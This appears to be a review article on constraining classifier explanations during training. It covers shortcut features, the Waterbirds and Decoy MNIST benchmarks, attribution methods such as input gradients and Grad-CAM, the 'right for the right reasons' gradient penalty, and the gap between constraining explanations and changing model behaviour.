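# Training-time constraints on model attention and explanations specified in natural language

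## Shortcuts, explanations and the cost of saying what matters

Training-time constraints on explanations are methods for controlling what evidence a machine-learning classifier uses. A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training data, including some that have little to do with the task. For example, it may classify birds by the scenery behind them. In the language-based variants, a person writes a sentence about what the model should or should not use, and software turns it into a mask over the image, a set of words or a concept. An extra term in the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) grows when explanations of the model's predictions depart from what the person specified. This constrains the explanations, but it may not change how the model makes decisions.

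The usual cautionary example comes from medicine. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients by predicting their risk of readmission to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia is actually more dangerous for people with asthma, but those in the dataset had received better care from the start, which affected their recorded outcomes. Rich Caruana (2017), who worked on the original study in the 1990s, gives the outcome as death rather than readmission. He adds that doctors treated asthmatics aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, and that asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The team noticed the problem because one of the methods they compared produced readable rules, and one rule linked asthma to lower risk. Neural networks were the most accurate models in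 the study, but the team used logistic regression on patients instead. A later, more transparent model found the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suspects that the old network had learned those patterns too, without anyone knowing.

The asthma pattern was true of the data, and Caruana calls learning it "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer could use it to forecast deaths under existing care, but a hospital could not use it to decide whom to send home, because acting on the prediction would take away the treatment that made it true. Because the intended use matters, a *shortcut* here means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Much of the literature calls this a spurious feature. A *core feature* defines the label and keeps predicting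 it when conditions change.

### Two datasets with a planted shortcut

Nobody knows every shortcut in a set of hospital records, which makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Researchers therefore build datasets with a shortcut they added themselves.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset from bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often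 on both backgrounds. These sets contain 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) also uses a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, in which bird type and background match in every training image. The training labels are therefore equally consistent with sorting by bird and sorting by background. When Petryk and colleagues kept the training set but relabelled the validation and test images by background, an ordinary network given no description of the task scored 86.75%.

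Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images mixed in the training proportions, but wrong on every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore divide the test images into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut (four in Waterbirds), and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ordinary training, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted every training image, including the 56 exceptions, so the failure did not show up in training accuracy. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

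Waterbirds is still commonly used but has some known weaknesses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that moderately changing the species in the minority group noticeably lowered most methods' worst-group accuracy. A good score on the standard test shows robustness only to the one shift in that test. The paper also uses a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

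Decoy MNIST is a simpler dataset that Ross and colleagues made by adding a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In training images, the shade of the patch is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a dark one (30). In test images, the shade is random. Switching from the original MNIST to Decoy MNIST raised a small network's training accuracy from 98% to 99.6% but lowered its test accuracy from 96% to 55%.

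In both datasets, the shortcut and the core feature occupy different pixels. This separation helps any method that uses masks, but real data may not have it.

### Heat maps and the Pointing Game

An *attribution* gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Over an image, the scores form a heat map. Ross and colleagues use the *input gradient*, the derivative of the output $\hat{y}$ with respect to each input value $x_d$:

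$$g_d = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_d}$$

A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the prediction. The gradient takes little computation and has the full resolution of the image. If the network is differentiable, the gradient can also be included in the training loss, as Ross and colleagues do. However, it describes the model only very close to one input, and it can be too small to be informative where the model is confident.

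Class activation maps work further inside the network. The late layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of *feature maps*, coarse grids in which each number records how strongly some visual pattern is present at that position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, defined the *class activation map* (CAM) for class $c$ as a weighted sum of these grids,

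$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects it to the class in the output layer. Added up over all positions, the map gives back the class score, so it is an exact account of where in the final grid the score came from. This holds only if the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages straight into the output layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, usually at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy.

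*Grad-CAM*, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, drops that requirement by taking the weights from gradients:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k$ is again a feature map, $y^c$ is the class score, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of that score averaged over the $Z$ positions of the map. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that raise the class score. The two methods agree on the architecture that CAM needs. The resulting heatmap is coarse, for example 14 by 14 cells on VGG, a widely used network of the time, and has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

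Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) repeatedly hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the network's average output in the trials where that pixel was visible.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, proposed the *Pointing Game* to score such maps. A map for a given object category gets a hit if its highest point falls on an object of that category, within a margin of 15 pixels, and a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits, averaged over categories. It doesn't depend on how much of the object the map covers or whether the classifier got the label right. A high score can also be easy to get. On one of their two datasets, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%.

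Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to compare methods of making saliency maps. A map scores a hit if its peak falls on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that, when used to compare maps, the game rewards agreement with people. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a faithful map peaks on the road and counts as a miss. Petryk and colleagues instead use the game to compare classifiers, checking whether the peak of a RISE map falls inside the outline of the bird. For this purpose, a peak on the background should count as a miss. But the score is reliable only if the RISE map is faithful to the classifier, and because only the peak counts, a prediction can score a hit even when the background contributes a good deal to it.

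### Labels, masks and sentences

Using a sentence about an image requires a model that connects text with pictures. A *vision-language model* is trained on both together. The most important one here is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. It scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is high when the text fits the image. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the scores of the true pairs and lowered the score of every mismatched combination.

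CLIP can classify a picture by scoring it against a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and choosing the phrase with the highest score. This gave 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. On Waterbirds, however, Petryk and colleagues found that CLIP often did worse than an ordinary classifier, presumably because few web captions contain the word "landbird". CLIP can still recognise a bird, which is enough to indicate where a classifier should attend. Its score is one number for the whole image, so Petryk and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to it to get a map.

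A sentence competes with two older ways of giving a model the same information.

| | Group labels | Masks | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | the background type of each image | the relevant or irrelevant region of each image | a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" |
| Amount for Waterbirds | 4,795 labels | up to 4,795 drawings | one phrase, or a few variants |
| Must the person know the shortcut? | yes | no, if they mark the core feature | no, if they name the core feature |
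| Usable when training has no exceptions? | no | yes | yes |
| Can separate features that share pixels? | yes | no | not once it has become a mask |

Group labels work well when they are complete. Sagawa and colleagues use them in *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Combined with early stopping, it brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. Incomplete labels can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO reached 83% on the minority groups with all labels present but about 44% with only some of them, which is below the 60% of ordinary training. A method designed for missing labels reached about 65%. Choosing the wrong attribute seems to do less damage. On CelebA, 162,770 training portraits where hair colour is the label and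 gender the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes, and still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right label and 37.8% without group DRO.

Group labels can capture gender in CelebA, but a mask cannot, because gender has no region of its own in a portrait. However, group labels only help if the training data includes exceptions to the shortcut. In Waterbirds-100%, two of the four groups are empty, so reweighting cannot help them.

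Masks carry more detail per image and take longer to make, although a complete set may not be necessary. On a toy dataset of tiny coloured images, where two rules both fit the labels, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the data) to switch a network from one rule to the other. When they included annotated images in every training batch, 50 were enough. It is unclear whether so few masks would be enough for photographs, because the irrelevant region in this experiment was always the same four corner pixels.

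When the guidance is a sentence, the vision-language model has to apply it to each image, and it can make mistakes. Some words are ambiguous. ImageNet contains both the bird and the construction machine called "crane", and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP cannot tell which is meant from the name alone. Petryk and colleagues expect trouble with compositional phrases such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", and they warn that CLIP may bring in biases from its own training data. They also say their method cannot handle an age classifier whose training data link age to race. Both features appear in the same face, so no mask can separate them, even though the instruction "ignore race" is easy to write.

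## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature, while the rest of the input stays fixed, changes its output. Write the classifier as $f(b, g)$, where $b$ stands for the bird and $g$ for the background. It relies on the background if, for some bird $b$ and some pair of backgrounds $g$ and $g'$,

$$f(b, g) \neq f(b, g')$$

To say that a classifier relies on a feature is to make a claim about an intervention. Comparing bird photographs with different backgrounds isn't enough to establish that a classifier relies on the background, because the birds usually differ too. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, and separates the value a feature has in the world from the value fed into the algorithm. An experimenter can set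 the second value without knowing how the features affect one another in the world. For example, it is easy to test whether a model's risk score for pneumonia patients falls when the asthma entry changes from 0 to 1, even though it may be hard to find out what asthma does to those patients.

Reliance also comes in degrees. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines *model reliance* as the change in a model's loss when a new random draw replaces the feature. Ross and colleagues ran a cruder test of this kind. They added four flower measurements to the tumour measurements in a cancer dataset and trained a small network on the combined data. Its test accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data.

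### Encoding, sensitivity and attribution

A network can carry information about a feature without using it. The usual way to check for such information is *probing*, or training a small classifier to predict the feature from the network's internal activations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, probed networks trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom half defined the label, but the top half matched it in every training image. The networks scored 0% on the worst group of test images, where the halves disagreed. Yet for two of the three kinds of harder picture, a logistic regression on the networks' last features predicted the bottom picture's class with high accuracy.

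Probing can also mislead because a feature may be easy to decode from a layer where it doesn't affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing them flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, where it had no causal effect, and began to affect the output only near layer 36.

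Networks seem to encode information they don't use fairly often. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 945 combinations of signal feature, task and model, and classed 68.6% as both encoded and causally used, and 21.1% as encoded only. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This test is narrower than changing the input, since the feature might reach the output by another route.

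On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network can rely on both the core feature and the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version where bird and background always matched. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its class scores were close to the sum of one score for the bird and one for the background, so an unusual background could outweigh the bird.

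Sensitivity to small changes is also distinct from reliance. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define three ways in which a function can fail to depend on a feature $x_j$:

- **Globally:** changing $x_j$ never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are.
- **Locally:** changing $x_j$ has no effect in some neighbourhood of a given input.
- **Pointwise:** the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is zero at a given input.

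For smooth functions, global independence implies local independence, which implies a zero derivative. The reverse implications fail. For example, $x^2$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ but depends on $x$ everywhere around it. A zero input gradient is therefore the weakest of these conditions. Raskutti and colleagues found gradients close to zero on handwritten digits that a network classified correctly and with high confidence.

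Attribution methods add their own errors, because a score depends on how the method treats missing features. Janzing and colleagues use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. When both inputs are 1, the output is $1/2$ above its average. If the method fills in a missing feature based on the known ones, it assigns $1/4$ to each feature, although the function ignores $x_2$. If it draws the missing feature independently of the known ones, it assigns the whole $1/2$ to $x_1$.

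Some researchers want $x_2$ to receive credit because it carries information about $x_1$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds a drawback on each side. Guessing missing features requires a model of how the features are related, while drawing them independently produces inputs unlike any in the data. Drawing them independently is better suited to studying what a trained classifier does, since it tests the function itself.

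An attribution can also miss a feature that matters. Ross and colleagues tried LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, on the table of flowers and tumours. LIME identified one feature as important, a tumour measurement, even though accuracy dropped when the flower measurements were removed.

### Four hard cases

Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical in all the data. The rules $f = x_2$ and $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ then give the same output on every example, but only the second relies on $x_1$. Raskutti and colleagues show this by changing $x_1$ alone, which moves the second rule's output from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(2,0) = 1$. The input $(2,0)$ never occurs in the data, so someone has to construct it. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining wouldn't reveal the difference, because the new model could use $x_2$ and do equally well. That procedure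 tests whether the task needs $x_1$, not whether this model uses it.

Either cue can also be sufficient on its own. If the output is 1 whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, then changing one cue at $(1,1)$ has no effect. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. The rule still relies on both cues, because changing either one at $(0,0)$ changes the output. A test that only removes one cue from images that contain both would not detect this reliance, so the definition has to cover many inputs.

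A classifier can rely on a feature that affects its output only in combination with another feature. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is heads, neither flip alone is correlated with the output, but changing either one always changes it. Averaging can hide this reliance. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, $f = x_1 x_2$ and $x_2$ averages zero, so the average prediction is the same for every value of $x_1$. It is safer to measure the change on each input, then average the sizes of the changes. A test on clear photographs could also miss a classifier's reliance on the background if the background affects only the classification of birds that are hard to identify.

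Context can be legitimate evidence. Petryk and colleagues trained a classifier to tell cuts of red meat apart in photographs where sauce appears more often with baby back ribs than with steak. They treat such patterns as a source of bias, but someone sorting restaurant photos might want the classifier to use the sauce. An intervention can show whether the classifier relies on it, but the person who sets the task decides whether it should. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise let the analyst judge whether a dependence is spurious in a given application. A language specification records that judgement, and the phrase "a photo of meat" excludes the sauce whether or not the person who wrote it thought about sauce.

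Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Its output changes when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler", because the names indicate the film's genre. Deleting the names would leave other words that indicate genre. So the phrase "with the rest held fixed" is ambiguous for features like genre or race, which many parts of the input can indicate.

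Veitch and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by intervening further back. Let $Z$ be the thing that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here every trace of the genre changes together, including the cast and the plot, but nobody can observe the review that someone would have written about a different film. Statistical checks for proxies don't fully solve the problem. One that Raskutti and colleagues describe measures how much information a feature adds about a protected attribute beyond all the other features. Two identical proxies would both pass, since neither adds anything to the other.

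### A tie between the bird and the background

In Waterbirds-100%, bird and background always match in training, so redundancy becomes a problem for learning as well as for testing. Among rules that use only the type of bird and the type of background, four classify the training set perfectly, because the training labels determine the answer for the two matching combinations but not for the two mismatched ones.

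| Answer "waterbird" when | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | right | right |
| the background is water | wrong | wrong |
| both are true | wrong | right |
| at least one is true | right | wrong |

More images of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes this situation in general terms. It considers the *Rashomon set*, which is all the models in a class whose loss is close to the best, and computes the range of their reliance on a given feature. For the four rules above, reliance on the background ranges from none to complete.

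The network that training produces depends on things like the architecture and the starting weights. The 38.4% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues measured suggests a mixture of rules, since a network using only the background would score zero on that group. On toy images with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues got the same rule every time they restarted training. They found the other rule without masks, by training a second network with a penalty on the inputs that had mattered most to the first. A third network, penalised for using either rule, did no better than chance. This procedure can list the candidate rules, but a person has to choose between them.

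Petryk and colleagues used phrases to make that choice. With "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", their method beat the strongest baseline by about 15 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. For the background task, which uses the same training set, they changed the phrases to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". The new network's worst-group accuracy was about 7 points higher than an ordinary network's 72.9%. The gain averaged over groups was only about 2 points, which makes it less likely that the phrases changed the rule completely. If the researchers chose training settings using the relabelled validation images, where bird and background vary independently, those images also provided outside information about which feature to use.

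### Two readings of "do not rely on the background"

The instruction can mean that outputs should stay the same when someone swaps the background:

$$f(b, g) = f(b, g') \quad \text{for all birds and all backgrounds that may occur}$$

Saying that a classifier does not rely on the background can also mean that its input gradients on background pixels are small on the training images. This second condition is easier to put into a loss because it needs no new images. Ross and colleagues justify it on the premise that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining them should change the behaviour too.

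Neither condition guarantees the other. A network could give identical outputs on every real forest and lake but react to a faint artificial pattern in the background pixels, which would give it large gradients there. In the other direction, a differentiable function can be flat at each training image and still change somewhere between a forest and a lake. The effect of a full swap is the sum of the gradients along the way,

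$$f(b, g') - f(b, g) = \sum_d (g'_d - g_d) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_d}\big(b,\; g + \alpha (g' - g)\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $d$ runs over the background pixels. The gradient at the original image covers only $\alpha = 0$.

The common tests measure different parts of this.

| Test | What it measures | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Same bird on two backgrounds | change in output | equal outputs |
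| Accuracy by group | difference in error rates between backgrounds | equal outputs, on average |
| Bird on a grey background | whether the bird is enough without scenery | neither |
| Input gradients on masked pixels | slope at one image | small gradients |
| Pointing Game with RISE | where the map of responses to hidden pixels peaks | neither directly |
| Probe on activations | what the network encodes | neither |

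Group accuracy is the most widely reported of these measures, but it is indirect because it compares different birds rather than the same bird on different backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues show that when the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, meaning that its predictions are statistically independent of $Z$ among inputs with the same label $Y$. In Waterbirds, bird type determines what is in the picture, so this condition amounts to equal accuracy on land and water for each type of bird. The condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. If moving a set of waterbirds from water to land corrected ten predictions and spoiled ten others, accuracy would stay the same even though twenty predictions had changed.

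An accuracy gap is easier to interpret in Waterbirds than in ordinary photographs. Backgrounds were assigned at random in the test images, so if accuracy on one type of bird differs between backgrounds by more than chance would explain, that suggests the background is responsible. In ordinary photographs, waterbirds on land might also be smaller in the frame or belong to different species, and either difference could contribute to the gap.

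A further complication of the grey-background test is that a network may treat the blank area as evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues point this out for their two-part images. With the top digit blacked out, the image may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a handwritten 1 usually has fewer white pixels.

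## The penalty on input gradients

A training loss can include the small-gradient reading directly, and Ross and colleagues built theirs around it. Take $N$ training examples, each with $D$ input values and one of $K$ classes. For example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. A person supplies a mask $A$, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that input value $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$. The loss is

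$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small and does not depend on the mask. The middle term is the explanation penalty. For every marked input value, it squares the slope of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that value, so slopes in either direction add to the loss. An example without a mask has $A_{nd} = 0$ everywhere and contributes nothing to this term, so a partly annotated dataset is enough.

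The middle term of the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, and the software must differentiate it again with respect to the weights to minimise the loss. Drucker and Le Cun used a similar method in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation", penalising all inputs equally to improve generalisation. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, found that a uniform penalty of this kind also makes networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. A mask that covers only some inputs instead discourages the network from learning particular rules.

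Speed is one reason to use input gradients, because training recomputes the explanation for every annotated example on each pass through the data. In a rough timing on a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation on Decoy MNIST, and the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

### Why the penalty shrinks gradients and keeps the input

The loss could instead reward large gradients on the bird. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a model that uses the right evidence should still have small gradients when it is far from its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant inputs should be, whereas zero is a clear target for irrelevant ones. However, the penalty does not direct the network towards the bird. If the mask misses part of the shortcut, the network can keep using that part without being penalised.

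A soft penalty tolerates imprecise human masks better than erasing the marked pixels, though erasure would be simpler. If an annotator accidentally covers the tip of a wing, erasure removes it, but under a soft penalty the network can still use it if doing so lowers the cross-entropy enough. Erasure also requires choosing what to put in the gap, and the network can treat even a blank area as evidence. The penalty needs masks only during training, while a classifier trained on erased backgrounds would probably need them for new images too.

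Ross and colleagues also let the mask vary by example, because a feature's importance in a nonlinear model can depend on the other features. With a single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset, each feature would have to be important either everywhere or nowhere.

### A logistic model with a decoy

The choice of what to differentiate makes a large difference, as a model with two features shows. Let $x_1$ be the core feature and $x_2$ a decoy, and let the model give the true class the probability

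$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + 2x_2)}}$$

The decoy's weight is 2. Suppose $p = 0.9$ on some training example, so the model is right and fairly confident. The slope with respect to the decoy depends on which function of $p$ the penalty uses.

| Function differentiated | Slope in $x_2$ | At $p = 0.9$ | Squared | At $p = 0.5$ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p + \log(1-p)$, summed over classes | $2(1-2p)$ | −1.6 | 2.56 | 0 | 0 |
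| $\log p$, true class only | $2(1-p)$ | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| $p$, the probability itself | $2p(1-p)$ | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At $p = 0.9$, the summed version is 64 times as large as the true-class version, although the decoy has the same weight in both. As $p$ approaches 1, the penalties in the lower two rows approach 0, while the summed version approaches $2^2 = 4$, the square of the decoy's weight. This matters because a good shortcut makes the training examples easy, so the network is likely to be confident on the examples where it uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues chose the log-probability because it performed best in practice. Summing over classes was only slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

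The summed version is zero at $p = 0.5$, whatever the decoy's weight. In slides for a 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues give an interpretation that explains this. The negated sum of the log-probabilities equals $K$ times the cross-entropy between a uniformly random guess and the prediction, which they describe as the "distance from total uncertainty". This distance is at its minimum when the model is totally uncertain, so its slope there is zero.

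Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by lowering the decoy's weight or by making the model less confident. With the weight still at 2, moving from $p = 0.9$ to $p = 0.6$ cuts the penalty from 2.56 to 0.16. Cross-entropy normally prevents this, since it would rise from about 0.11 to 0.51 on the example. When $\lambda_1$ is too large, however, cross-entropy has little effect on training, and Ross and colleagues found that their network then did no better than random guessing.

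In a logistic model the decoy has one weight for all inputs, so reducing the slope at a single example reduces it everywhere. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) analyses linear models whose gradient must stay close to that of a reference model. The constraint lowers a standard bound on how flexibly the models can fit data, and reducing the allowed deviation can lower the bound roughly in proportion. A neural network has no single weight for the decoy, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

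### Three datasets with a known shortcut

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They usually set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000, which made the first two terms of the loss similar in size. They recommend this balance because you can't find the best value with a validation set that contains the same shortcut as the training set. Setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

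Ross and colleagues' toy colour images measure 5 by 5 pixels and use four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither is true. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule. As they raised $\lambda_1$ or masked more images, the largest gradients gradually moved from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of the two rules.

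Masks could also reduce the training data needed. The network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images when everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. If recognising a bird is likewise harder than recognising a lake, a penalty on the lake may lower accuracy somewhat until the network has trained on enough birds.

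The second dataset, Iris-Cancer, is the table of tumour and flower measurements on which an ordinary network lost 11 points of accuracy when the flower measurements were missing. A network trained with a penalty on the four flower columns had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them, averaged over 350 random splits of the 100 rows.

On Decoy MNIST, the grey patches cut test accuracy to 55%. Penalizing the input gradients on the patches in every training image restored it to 96%, the level reached on the original digits.

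Simpler remedies would have worked on the last two datasets. Anyone who knew about the flower columns could have deleted them, and painting over the four corners of every digit image would have hidden the patches. The datasets are useful as tests because the experiments on both measure the model's outputs after changing the shortcut. A network that still used the patches despite having small gradients on them would have done badly on images with random patches.

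### Searching for other rules without masks

All three experiments relied on someone knowing the shortcut. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues propose *find-another-explanation*, the search that found the second rule on the toy colour images. After training the first network, they compute its input gradients on the whole training set. Wherever a gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one, they add the input value to a mask of values to treat as irrelevant. This usually selects 2% to 5% of the values. They train a second network with this mask, add the values where its gradients are largest, and train a third. The search ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

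On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, even though no one had marked the patches. Later networks sometimes relied on the patches again. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flowers, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. The results were less clear for newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the most important words changed from one network to the next and test accuracy was unstable.

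It can also be hard to tell whether a search has found every rule. On the toy colour images, the third network's accuracy was at chance, which is consistent with the images having only two rules. But Ross and colleagues had raised $\lambda_1$ to a million for that network, and they warn that the accuracy may be misleading because a penalty that large can ruin a network by itself. They give more weight to the explanations, which had stopped changing.

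Ross later described a simple case where the search fails. Suppose that each input has two values, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either value is enough to classify every example, but a network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Its gradients are then large for both values, the mask covers the whole input, and the second network merely gets a uniform penalty. Ross's solution is to train several networks at once and add a penalty on the similarity of their gradients $v$ and $w$ at the same input:

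$$\mathrm{sim}(v, w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. Two networks trained with it learned the two single-feature rules. Waterbirds-100% may pose the same difficulty for the original search, because a network trained on it seems to add up evidence from the bird and the background.

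### From explanations to behaviour

The case for the penalty as a way of changing decisions, and not only heat maps, rests on a short argument by Ross and colleagues:

1. Explanations faithfully describe how the model behaves.
2. Training with the penalty makes the explanations agree with what a person knows about the task.
3. So the model's behaviour should come to agree more closely with that knowledge.

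Anyone can check the second premise on the training data by computing the gradients again after training, provided the person's mask was correct. The first premise is the contested one. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", which is true by definition for very small changes to the input. But the conclusion is about large changes, such as replacing a lake with a forest.

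In the logistic model, the explanation is the slope of the probability with respect to the decoy, which is 0.18 at $p = 0.9$. If the decoy falls by 0.01, the slope predicts a drop of 0.0018 in the probability, which is almost exactly right. If the decoy falls by 2, the slope predicts a drop of 0.36, but the probability drops by 0.76, from 0.90 to 0.14.

Some recent definitions make this dependence explicit. One measure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares the change that an attribution $\phi$ predicts with the change that actually occurs in the model's score $s$, when $I$ is the amount subtracted from the input $x$:

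$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on which changes $I$ the average includes. The squared error is close to zero for the first change to the decoy and about 0.16 for the second. The paper also points out that when two measures rank the same explanations differently, the choice of measure partly determines which explanation seems more faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. Gradient methods fall short by that definition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which aren't the changes people have in mind.

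The argument also works only if the first premise holds for networks trained with the penalty. This is a stronger requirement than faithfulness in ordinary networks, because the penalty is designed to change the explanations.

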